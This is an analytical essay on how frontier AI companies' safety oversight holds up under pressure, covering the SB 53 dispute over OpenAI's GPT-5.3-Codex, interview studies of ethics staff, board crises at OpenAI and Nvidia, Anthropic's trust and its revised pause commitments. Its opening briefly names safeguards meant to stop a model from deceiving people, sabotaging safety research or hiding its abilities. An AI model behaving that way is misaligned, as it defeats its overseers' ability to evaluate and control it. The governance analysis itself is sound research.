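An early dispute under California's SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

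OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

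The Midas Project and OpenAI disagreed about both the rule and the facts. According to the Midas Project, a high cyber rating alone triggered the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI measured itself. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that these were inconclusive, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

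Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Encode isn't neutral, and its founder was one of the seven experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel, but OpenAI had an even more obvious interest in its own reading of the wording.

When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the complaint, the office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation. At that point, the public knew about the accusation and the denial but couldn't find out whether anyone with legal powers was looking into them.

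The dispute casts doubt on the value of a good score for a framework. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75% for the clarity of its release procedure, the highest mark any company got, yet OpenAI called the wording ambiguous during the dispute. The dispute also didn't test whether the Safety Advisory Group could stop a release, because the group agreed with the company's position.

It would also be unfair to compare companies by counting such complaints, because a company with a vaguer framework would be much harder to accuse. The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published a risk category, a list of safeguards and a report that mentioned both.

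### Wording, disclosure and conduct

Suppose Halden's safety committee refuses to approve the model on 25 May, the chief executive overrules it, and the launch goes ahead on 1 June. Each method would detect something different.

| Method | What it can detect | What it would find at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Wording | Whether the framework lets the chief executive overrule the committee |
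| Grading by experts (Future of Life Institute) | Wording, disclosure, and conduct that has become public | The overruling, but only if an employee, a lawsuit or a journalist had revealed it |
| Checking promises against company publications (Wang and colleagues) | Disclosure | Points for testing the model and reporting the results |
| Searching for documents that a law requires (Wright and colleagues) | Disclosure, and conduct where publishing is itself the duty and the law clearly applies | A published report, which looks like compliance |
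| Comparing a release with the company's own framework (the Midas Project) | Conduct, if the rule is clear and the relevant facts are public | A possible breach, if the report mentions the three successful attacks and Halden can't argue that the safeguards still "withstood" them |

Halden could do well on most of these checks in the same week that its committee turned out to have no effective control. An outsider would need the committee's minutes, or an account from someone who was present, to learn what happened between 25 May and 1 June.

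## Interviews with staff and comparisons of companies

People who saw a company overrule its own reviewers rarely say so in public, but some have spoken to researchers anonymously. Most of them work in "responsible AI", the industry's name for efforts to make AI products fair, private, explainable and safe. They usually deal with problems like racial bias rather than the risk that AI could help someone make biological weapons. The researchers rarely name the companies, so it is unclear how many are frontier developers. But like Halden's safety committee, these staff have to question products that other people want to launch.

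*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at well-known companies with offices in California. Most were team leaders or senior staff with some responsibility for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people from 19 organisations, including engineers, lawyers and product managers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, four of whom worked on machine learning but not on responsible AI.

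These samples aren't representative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may be barred from talking by their contracts, so it's hard to guess which way the samples are biased.

### Advice without a veto

The staff Ali and colleagues interviewed mostly found product teams friendly but could usually only recommend changes before a launch, not require them. A former ethics worker at a large technology company said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of someone's product. A research leader told Metcalf and colleagues that if employees see an ethics process as a pointless obstacle, they won't follow it, "because they don't have to".

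Staff who can't require changes have to persuade product teams to make them. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and offered to help them make a better product. Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person came to his presentation. These tactics sometimes worked, but staff put most of their effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others, so this kind of oversight is probably weakest where a company needs it most. It also works badly when safety and product quality conflict. If Halden's safeguards against biological weapons also blocked harmless questions from biology students, nobody could convince the product team that the safeguards improved the product.

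In the interviews by Rakova and colleagues, several people said their seniority was the reason their coworkers listened to their concerns. Many others had little standing, since 14 of the 26 interviewees worked alone on responsible AI and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. The researchers later ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where several groups recommended a veto that could stop an AI project and that nobody could overrule.

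Some product managers do little about responsible AI because they think another team has dealt with it. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found this mostly at larger, more specialised organisations, where one manager said he trusted that his colleagues had already approved the tool he was using. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers at large technology firms about their companies' responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team. Six replies are far too few to estimate how many product managers are unaware of these teams, but they suggest that a manager could assume a tool had been approved when nobody had approved it.

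### Deadlines, reorganisations and personal risk

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that reviews went best when a product was still an idea. But teams often came to them after training a model, shortly before launch, when any serious objection meant a delay. Executives had set the launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. One interviewee said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but the teams felt they had no time for them.

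Objectors also had to meet a high standard of proof. An intern at a large technology company had to find evidence that its platform was causing real-world harm, and that this harm outweighed the downsides of restricting the product. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. If a company requires proof before it delays a launch, uncertainty favours the launch. At Halden, an inconclusive test of whether the model was dangerous would have the same effect as a test that found it safe.

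The same intern's team had three bosses in three months. Technology companies reorganise often, and this particularly harms staff who depend on personal relationships, because they lose their allies and have to start again. The organisation chart may still show an ethics team of the same size. Staff would find it easier to keep a written power to stop a release when their manager changes than to keep influence based on a personal relationship.

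Employees who object may also damage their careers, since companies tend to promote people for launching products and improving commercial measures. Ali and colleagues interviewed one person who left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch, and felt he would have no protection when he reported it. Interviewees thought the risk was often greater for people from marginalised groups.

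Company policies don't necessarily remove this risk. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's safety framework 25% on encouraging staff to speak up. The framework lets any employee report a possible violation, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. SB 53 now gives some safety staff legal protection, which the people in these early studies didn't have.

### More formal roles since 2023

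Responsible AI work has become more organised since those interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individuals improvising, while those since 2023 describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests, compulsory checklists, internal audits and steering committees. Evidence from 2019 about lone volunteers is therefore probably a poor guide to large companies today.

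Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. This figure counts studies, not companies, and some companies may appear in many of them. It also combines studies from the whole period, so it can't show whether the problem has got better or worse. One study in the review did follow the same 26 practitioners from 2020 to 2023, and they thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But a company can take ethics more seriously without giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

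Some companies seem to have given reviewers that power. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described compulsory assessments at the start of a project, after which a committee had to review and approve any "sensitive use". Most of them liked the process. Their accounts are evidence against the claim that formal structures are useless, but don't include how often a committee refused.

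The people who are supposed to use a formal process can also resist it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes the work of researchers who joined a technology organisation to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and interviewing five people, they concluded that the bigger problem was that practitioners felt little connection to these processes and resisted them. Specialist roles may make this worse by giving everyone else a reason to leave the problem to the specialists. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study of 25 AI practitioners at one large technology company, takes its title from such a remark.

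### Frimpong's comparison of four companies

Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to explain how competition weakens oversight. It attributes ethics suppression, in which formal oversight has little practical effect, to shifts in authority, timing, the ability to escalate concerns and company priorities.

He distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language or structures mainly to look responsible, without changing its behaviour much. Halden would be ethics washing if it set up its safety committee to impress investors and never meant to listen to it. Creating the committee sincerely, letting it delay two launches, and then beginning to ignore it when a strong rival appeared would be ethics suppression.

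A company whose oversight committee has lost its influence needs a different remedy from one whose committee never had any, just as deliberate and unplanned decoupling need different remedies. The difference is hard to see from outside, since both companies have a committee and launch on schedule. Frimpong's wording also blurs it, because his main definition requires only that oversight has little effect now, which covers a committee that never had influence, but elsewhere he says that oversight must lose influence.

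Frimpong read company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded the evidence on five dimensions:

- **Ethics structures:** the principles, review processes and safety teams that a company has.
- **Operational authority:** whether oversight could influence development or release.
- **Competitive pressure:** signs of urgency, rivalry or pressure to grow.
- **Escalation capacity:** whether staff could raise a concern and get a review or a delay.
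- **Governance outcome:** whether oversight kept its influence, or the company constrained, bypassed or weakened it.

He found ethics structures at all four companies but concluded that they had less authority than their visibility suggested. Competition shortened reviews, and even Microsoft's well-developed governance was at risk. None of the companies openly rejected ethics, so he attributed the problem to incentives, deadlines and divided authority.

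| Company | Main evidence | Frimpong's conclusion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The dismissals of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and cuts to ethics teams | Responsibility was spread across too many units | For the cuts, he cites a 2019 article about Google scrapping an AI ethics board |
| OpenAI | Departures of safety researchers, changes to safety teams, and the 2023 leadership crisis | Urgency left less room for caution and dissent | Departures don't show which decisions the safety staff lost |
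| Meta | Rapid release of its Llama models, and older disputes about content on its platforms | Oversight reacted to releases instead of shaping them | He relies partly on a 2018 book about content moderation, which is older than Llama |
| Microsoft | Its Responsible AI Standard, its partnership with OpenAI, and the fast launch of Copilot | Mature governance is still exposed to pressure | He describes no case in which managers overruled reviewers |

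### Problems with the comparison

The biggest problem is how Frimpong chose the companies. Each had to develop advanced AI, have a published ethics framework, face strong competitive pressure, and have a documented controversy or internal dispute. The last two criteria nearly guarantee that he would find pressure and weak oversight together.

Suppose half of 40 AI companies face intense competition. In each half, ten companies have weak oversight and ten have strong oversight, so competition makes no difference. If public disputes happen mainly where oversight is weak, a researcher who picks four companies with both intense competition and a public dispute will probably find weak oversight at all four. The researcher could easily blame competition, even though weak oversight is just as common at companies without intense competition. Frimpong's study includes no company under low pressure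 that would reveal such a mistake.

Public sources also tend to omit cases in which oversight worked. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. If Microsoft's reviewers had quietly stopped several products, Frimpong might have found no record of it. He acknowledges that conflict is less visible at Microsoft than at Google and OpenAI, but says that ethics structures had limited authority at all four companies. His evidence shows that Microsoft had a review system and was launching products quickly, but not that the quick launches weakened the review system.

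Some of the coding dimensions overlap, too. If oversight couldn't influence a release, Frimpong would record low authority and probably also a weakened outcome, so the two would go together by definition. He also coded all the documents alone. The two people who scored the White House commitments often disagreed even on yes-or-no questions, and Frimpong's questions require more judgement, so a second reader might well have disagreed with him.

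He acknowledges several of these limits, including the single coder and the lack of interviews and internal records, and says he aims to develop a theory rather than to generalise statistically. The study is useful for that purpose because it identifies plausible ways oversight could lose influence. The interviews independently support several of them, particularly advisory roles and rushed reviews.

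But the interviews also complicate his explanation. Staff described weak authority to Metcalf and colleagues and to Rakova and colleagues in 2019 or earlier, years before companies rushed to release chatbots. Competition may already have mattered, and one executive complained that following ethical rules would put the company at a disadvantage. But staff also blamed commercial targets, reorganisations and a lack of support from senior managers. All of these could weaken oversight at a company without a close rival, and they might continue even if every developer agreed to slow down.

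### Comparing reviews before and after a rival's release

A better study would follow the same reviewers as competitive pressure changes. Suppose Halden gives researchers its review records, and a rival unexpectedly releases a much better coding model. Halden doesn't choose the date, so the researchers can compare its reviews in the six months before and after. They also need products that the release barely affects, such as Halden's weather-forecasting models, in case something else changed at the company. They count how often a reviewer's objection led to a delay or a change in the product. The results might look like this:

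| Halden's products | Before the rival's release | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12 of 20 objections (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | −30 points |
| Weather forecasting | 10 of 20 (50%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | −5 points |

Reviewers lost 25 percentage points more influence over coding products than over weather products. That would fit Frimpong's theory, but with so few objections, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. If six companies had the same results, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, assuming the objections were independent.

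The researchers would also have to check that the objections were equally serious before and after the rival's release. After the release, Halden's reviewers might raise only their strongest concerns because they expected to lose, so their success rate could stay the same even as their influence fell. Managers might also have a good reason to overrule them if the rival's model already gave everyone the dangerous capability. Independent experts could rate the seriousness of each concern, including those in the testers' notes that never became formal objections, without knowing when it arose or what Halden decided. The researchers should also record how many days each review lasted and whether the reviewers saw the full test results, because losing time or access requires a different remedy from losing authority.

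Getting the records would be the hardest part. Companies that volunteered would probably be the ones most confident in their oversight, and their lawyers might remove the most interesting cases. A regulator that can demand information, such as the European Commission, would be more likely to see everything.

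## Cases in which boards and trustees used or lacked their powers

A few fights over control of AI companies have been public enough for outsiders to follow almost day by day without company records. They involve directors and trustees, who have far more legal power than an ethics team. A board can dismiss a chief executive who wants a release, while Halden's safety committee can at most refuse the release.

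### What OpenAI's board could do in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a Harvard Law School paper, describes how few legal limits these directors faced. They chose their own successors, so investors couldn't vote them out. They apparently owned little or no equity in the subsidiary, and their only obligation seems to have been to the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

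On paper, the board had complete authority and was independent of investors. It was less independent of the managers, because three of its six members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

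### Five days in November

At noon on 17 November 2023, the other directors, without Brockman, told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Brockman resigned in protest. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the dismissal minutes beforehand.

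Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI that day while privately pressing for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that their duty couldn't include letting the company collapse, one of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to run a new research team. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal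 and now said publicly that he regretted it.

The board gave in on 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only original director to stay. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in May 2024, in an article republished by Mint, that Altman's behaviour had long undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They said several senior leaders had privately told the board that he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". If their account is right, the board lacked full access to the facts well before it lost its authority. Fried and Reiter cite press reports that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

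OpenAI's account comes from an internal investigation after Altman's return. The company said that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct did not "mandate removal". This doesn't contradict the former directors, since a board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct doesn't require it. According to Toner and McCauley, OpenAI gave few reasons for the conclusion and didn't share the report with staff or the public.

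Both accounts come from interested parties. Two directors were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, and the company was explaining why it had kept the person they dismissed. It is still unclear how much AI safety had to do with the dismissal. Fried and Reiter mention worries about hasty commercialisation, but also a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and possibly personal tensions.

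### The restructuring of October 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which its nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding but lost control of the company. OpenAI also wanted to remove the cap on investors' profits, apparently because the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had made new funding conditional on that. But it needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talks with their offices, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control.

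The final arrangement dates from 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Fried and Reiter set out the Foundation's main powers:

- It appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if two-thirds of their votes agree, but the Foundation picks the replacements.
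- It can veto changes to the company's public purpose and certain major transactions.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. At Halden, a committee with the power to halt any release could have stopped the launch without first deciding whether three successful attacks in forty were too many.

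The attorneys general also keep some power. They can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission or fails to remove such directors, and in principle if the safety committee neglects its work. Fried and Reiter word this cautiously because the officials' letters mainly set out their conditions for not objecting to the restructuring.

The Foundation's board has limited independence from the company's. Altman and all but one of the other Foundation directors initially sat on both boards, so most of the Foundation's directors would be reviewing their own decisions, although the safety committee's chair cannot sit on both. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing for The Conversation, raises the problem of overlapping boards and notes that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings. Without that word, a duty to consider only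 the mission does less to protect safety.

The Foundation has a 26% financial stake, but a special class of stock gives it a majority of the votes for directors. The same article confuses this stake with voting power when it says that the Foundation gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

The attorneys general changed the plans of OpenAI's managers, which the board had failed to do in 2023. OpenAI couldn't proceed without them or choose more lenient officials. But this was not a very hard test of their resolve, because they allowed OpenAI to remove its profit cap, as SoftBank had demanded. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later. Nobody knows whether the attorneys general would have insisted on the nonprofit's control if the investment had depended on ending it.

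### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call OpenAI's nonprofit directors mission guardians, people who may override investors for the sake of a company's stated public purpose. They argue that such guardians can do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs money, its founders and staff own shares, and nobody rewards a guardian for resisting them. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much because no one can dismiss them and "benefiting humanity" has no agreed measure, so nothing ties them to investors' interests or to a sensible way of pursuing the mission. They may therefore hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which the paper calls "double trouble".

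The paper's main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with nine independent directors, who chose their own successors, and two Unilever appointees. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private for about two decades. Then, in July 2021, the board decided to end sales in territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired. Unilever objected, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell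 the ice cream in Israel and the territories.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025. The new owner, Magnum, retroactively limited directors' terms to nine years, which forced out the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

The episode fits the theory well but not perfectly. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever published disappointing results in the same period. The directors also won concessions by suing Unilever over the transfer. In the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers, although the two sides later fought over whether it had kept these promises. Fried discloses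 that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article on the same company, blames the parent, arguing that a subsidiary with a social purpose is fatally exposed when its only shareholder has different motives and is unrestrained. On this reading, Ben & Jerry's needed stronger guardians, or at least Unilever needed stronger duties. The facts fit both readings, because the directors misjudged the extent of their power and Unilever could also bypass them. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the transfer broke the 2000 agreement.

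Fried and Reiter argue that the dismissal may have left OpenAI less safe. Altman stayed, while Murati, Sutskever and other researchers with a reputation for caution eventually left, some to found competitors. They might have left anyway, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if the board had not acted. The theory also rests on only three companies, the only ones Fried and Reiter found with guardians of this kind. They acknowledge that at Ben & Jerry's the arrangement worked well enough for twenty years. In 2008, by the directors' account, their objections persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont, a kind of success that attracts much less attention than a lawsuit.

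### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The third company is Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation. The main power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust is to appoint directors to the company's board, so the Trust can influence a release only indirectly. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a trustee who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have needed directors willing to overrule the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

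A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders, meaning a share well above half, can terminate the Trust and remove the directors it appointed, according to Fried and Reiter in a summary of their paper republished by EIN Presswire. They call this power a "kill switch", while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". They expect it to deter trustees from acting as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but admit that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

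The full terms of the provision are not public, and they matter a great deal. Suppose ending the Trust takes 75% of the votes. Outside investors can do it alone if founders and staff hold 20%, but need some of their votes if founders and staff hold 30%. Founders might also join the investors, especially if the Trust's directors had just tried to dismiss a founder.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026. A listing would change which shareholders could vote to override the trustees. Thousands of small shareholders would find it harder to organise a vote than a few large backers, though big funds might care less about the mission than investors who chose to back it early. Companies normally have to publish their charters when they list, so the share of votes needed might also become public.

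Fried and Reiter write that Anthropic had avoided a crisis like OpenAI's as of May 2026, and suggest that the kill switch may be the reason. But the record would look just as uneventful if trustees were afraid of losing their positions as it would if they got their way in private. Legal insulation from investors may also matter less than it appears to. Fried and Reiter class OpenAI's guardians in 2023 as "fully insulated" from investors, yet most of them were gone in five days, which may be less time than Anthropic's stockholders would need to organise a vote.

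### Nvidia's reversal in November 2026

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, has an ordinary board with no members charged with protecting a mission. Its board also parted with a celebrated chief executive and then took him back, though that crisis concerned his conduct and national security rather than AI safety.

Reports differ on when Jensen Huang resigned because Nvidia's board accepted his resignation on 11 November and the company submitted the regulatory filing on the 12th, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). News reports had linked him to a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and the board had already begun investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026)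 quotes the board's chair, Harvey Jones, who said on 17 November that Huang had disclosed behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, that the board had accepted his resignation unanimously, and that it did not intend to reinstate him.

On Sunday 22 November, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, and Nvidia announced it the next morning. Three directors had still backed him when the board turned him down, according to a Semafor report relayed by Dina (2026) in *‘We’ve got this’*.

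The pressure came from several sources. Observer reported that more than 200,000 people signed an open letter supporting Huang, including about 10,000 whom the organisers identified as Nvidia employees. Mint's *Nvidia Board decided to reinstate Jensen Huang on Sunday* says some candidates for his job had ruled themselves out. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the plan came together within hours and without the interim chief executive, Colette Kress.

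Investors' wishes are harder to infer from the share price. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 19% in the week of the resignation, but the scandal itself could explain much of that. They rose 5.2% in after-hours trading when the board refused to take Huang back, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO* (2026), though Nvidia had announced that day that its revenue had doubled. The clearest evidence, a gain of more than 31% on the day of the reinstatement, came too late to influence the vote.

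President Donald Trump, who had publicly called for Huang's return, claimed credit for it. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." The same report, citing an anonymous source, says that Vice President JD Vance urged directors over the weekend to bring Huang back.

Nvidia gave a different explanation. It said that directors had met Huang, were satisfied with his candour, and had heard from senior officials that his return posed no national security risk. This new information may have changed the directors' minds. But the administration that gave the reassurance had also lobbied for the outcome, and Nvidia didn't say which officials had spoken to the board.

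Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal damaged the board's credibility (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). The investigation continues, and Nvidia has set up a national security committee and begun looking for a chief compliance officer. The company therefore has more formal oversight than before the crisis, and it is again led by Huang, whose departure the board had recently called final.

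### Power over people who can leave

| Case | Legal power | What stood against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors couldn't dismiss the board | Staff could leave for Microsoft | The board reversed the dismissal |
| Ben & Jerry's, 2021–22 | Independent directors had primary responsibility for the mission and brand | Unilever controlled operations and could settle with the licensee | Sales continued permanently |
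| OpenAI, 2024–25 | The restructuring needed the attorneys general's consent | Investors wanted the profit cap removed | The nonprofit kept control, and the cap went |
| Nvidia, 2026 | The board could choose the chief executive | Staff, investors and the president wanted Huang back | The board reinstated him |

OpenAI's directors had legal control of the company, but its value lay mostly in its researchers, funding and supply of computing power, and the directors had no power to keep any of these. They could have destroyed the company by refusing to reinstate Altman, but he and most of the staff might then have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would have overseen them. Refusing would therefore have served OpenAI's mission only if the move had slowed the research or made it more careful.

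Employees could have signed the letter to protect their shares, so the 700 signatures don't show that 700 people admired Altman. Suppose an employee at Halden owns shares worth $2 million, and a competitor offers to replace them if she moves, though changing jobs would cost her $200,000 in other ways. If she stays and most of her colleagues leave, her shares become worthless. She does better by leaving once she thinks the chance of a mass departure is above 10%, because 10% of $2 million is $200,000. Each colleague who signs raises her estimate of that chance, and signing is much easier than leaving. A few dozen loyal employees and one rich competitor could therefore start a movement that almost everyone joins.

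Similarly, investors can't easily take back money they have already paid, but a company that expects to need billions more next year has to care what they think. Nvidia was earning record profits and didn't need investment, but it depended on the US government, which restricts exports of its chips and was investigating whether some had reached China illegally. That probably gave the president's opinion more weight with the company than 200,000 signatures.

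Gujarat's regulator was in a much stronger position than any of these boards, because a factory can't move to another state when someone cuts off its electricity. The attorneys general had a similar advantage over OpenAI. Toner and McCauley concluded from their own defeat that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments have to be involved.

### Did OpenAI's board simply act badly?

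The directors may have had enough power to prevail in 2023 but used it poorly. They gave their most important partner a few minutes' notice and the public one vague reason. Their first interim chief executive soon sided with the staff, and so did Sutskever, a fellow director. A board that had lined up a committed successor and explained its decision might have kept more of the staff on its side.

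The directors may have kept their decision secret because warning Microsoft earlier would have given Altman's supporters more time to organise. But that hardly explains why they said so little after the news was out.

Nvidia provides an imperfect check on this explanation. Its board hired outside lawyers, appointed an interim chief executive who had been the finance chief since 2013, and gave a reason for the departure that many companies would accept. It still reversed itself within two weeks, so good preparation is evidently not always enough. The check is imperfect because some of Huang's supporters thought this board had acted rashly too, and because an ordinary board is supposed to care about shareholders, who may want someone reinstated if his return adds 31% to the share price. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were supposed to hold out against investors when the mission required it.

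The two explanations are compatible. Directors who depend on people who can leave have little room for error, and OpenAI's directors made several errors. Determining which mattered more would require a case in which a well-prepared board published its reasons and faced the same threat of a walkout.

Dismissing a popular chief executive is also the most drastic thing a board can do. On the earlier assumptions, an eight-week delay to one model would cost Halden less than 1% of its annual revenue, and few employees would quit over it. OpenAI's board may therefore have had more control over a single release than over Altman. The events of 2023 don't show whether it did, because the board never publicly tried to block a release.

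## Pause promises and actual pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training or testing for days or weeks. A few months earlier, Anthropic had deleted the part of its safety framework that required it to pause training in certain circumstances. Comparing the promises with what the companies did gives some idea of how much written rules contributed to the pauses.

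### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set levels of dangerous capability and required stricter safeguards at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

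By May 2025 the promise had become more detailed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would treat a model as dangerous unless it could show that the model was well below the relevant threshold. If a model needed the stricter safeguards and the company couldn't supply them at once, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't possible either, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was protection against theft, delete its weights. The company would also monitor models still in training, and if one became as capable as the model that needed protecting, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", the required defences against theft.

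Those defences were enough for training to continue, even if the safeguards against misuse by customers still fell short. The promise was specific, but only Anthropic could enforce it, and its board could change the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### What replaced the promise

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

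Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

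Neither promise covers a close race against competitors whose precautions are poor or unknown, which is where competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Similarly, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if it couldn't rule out that a model was dangerous, but under the competitor clauses of 2026, it has no duty to delay if it can't find out what its rivals are doing.

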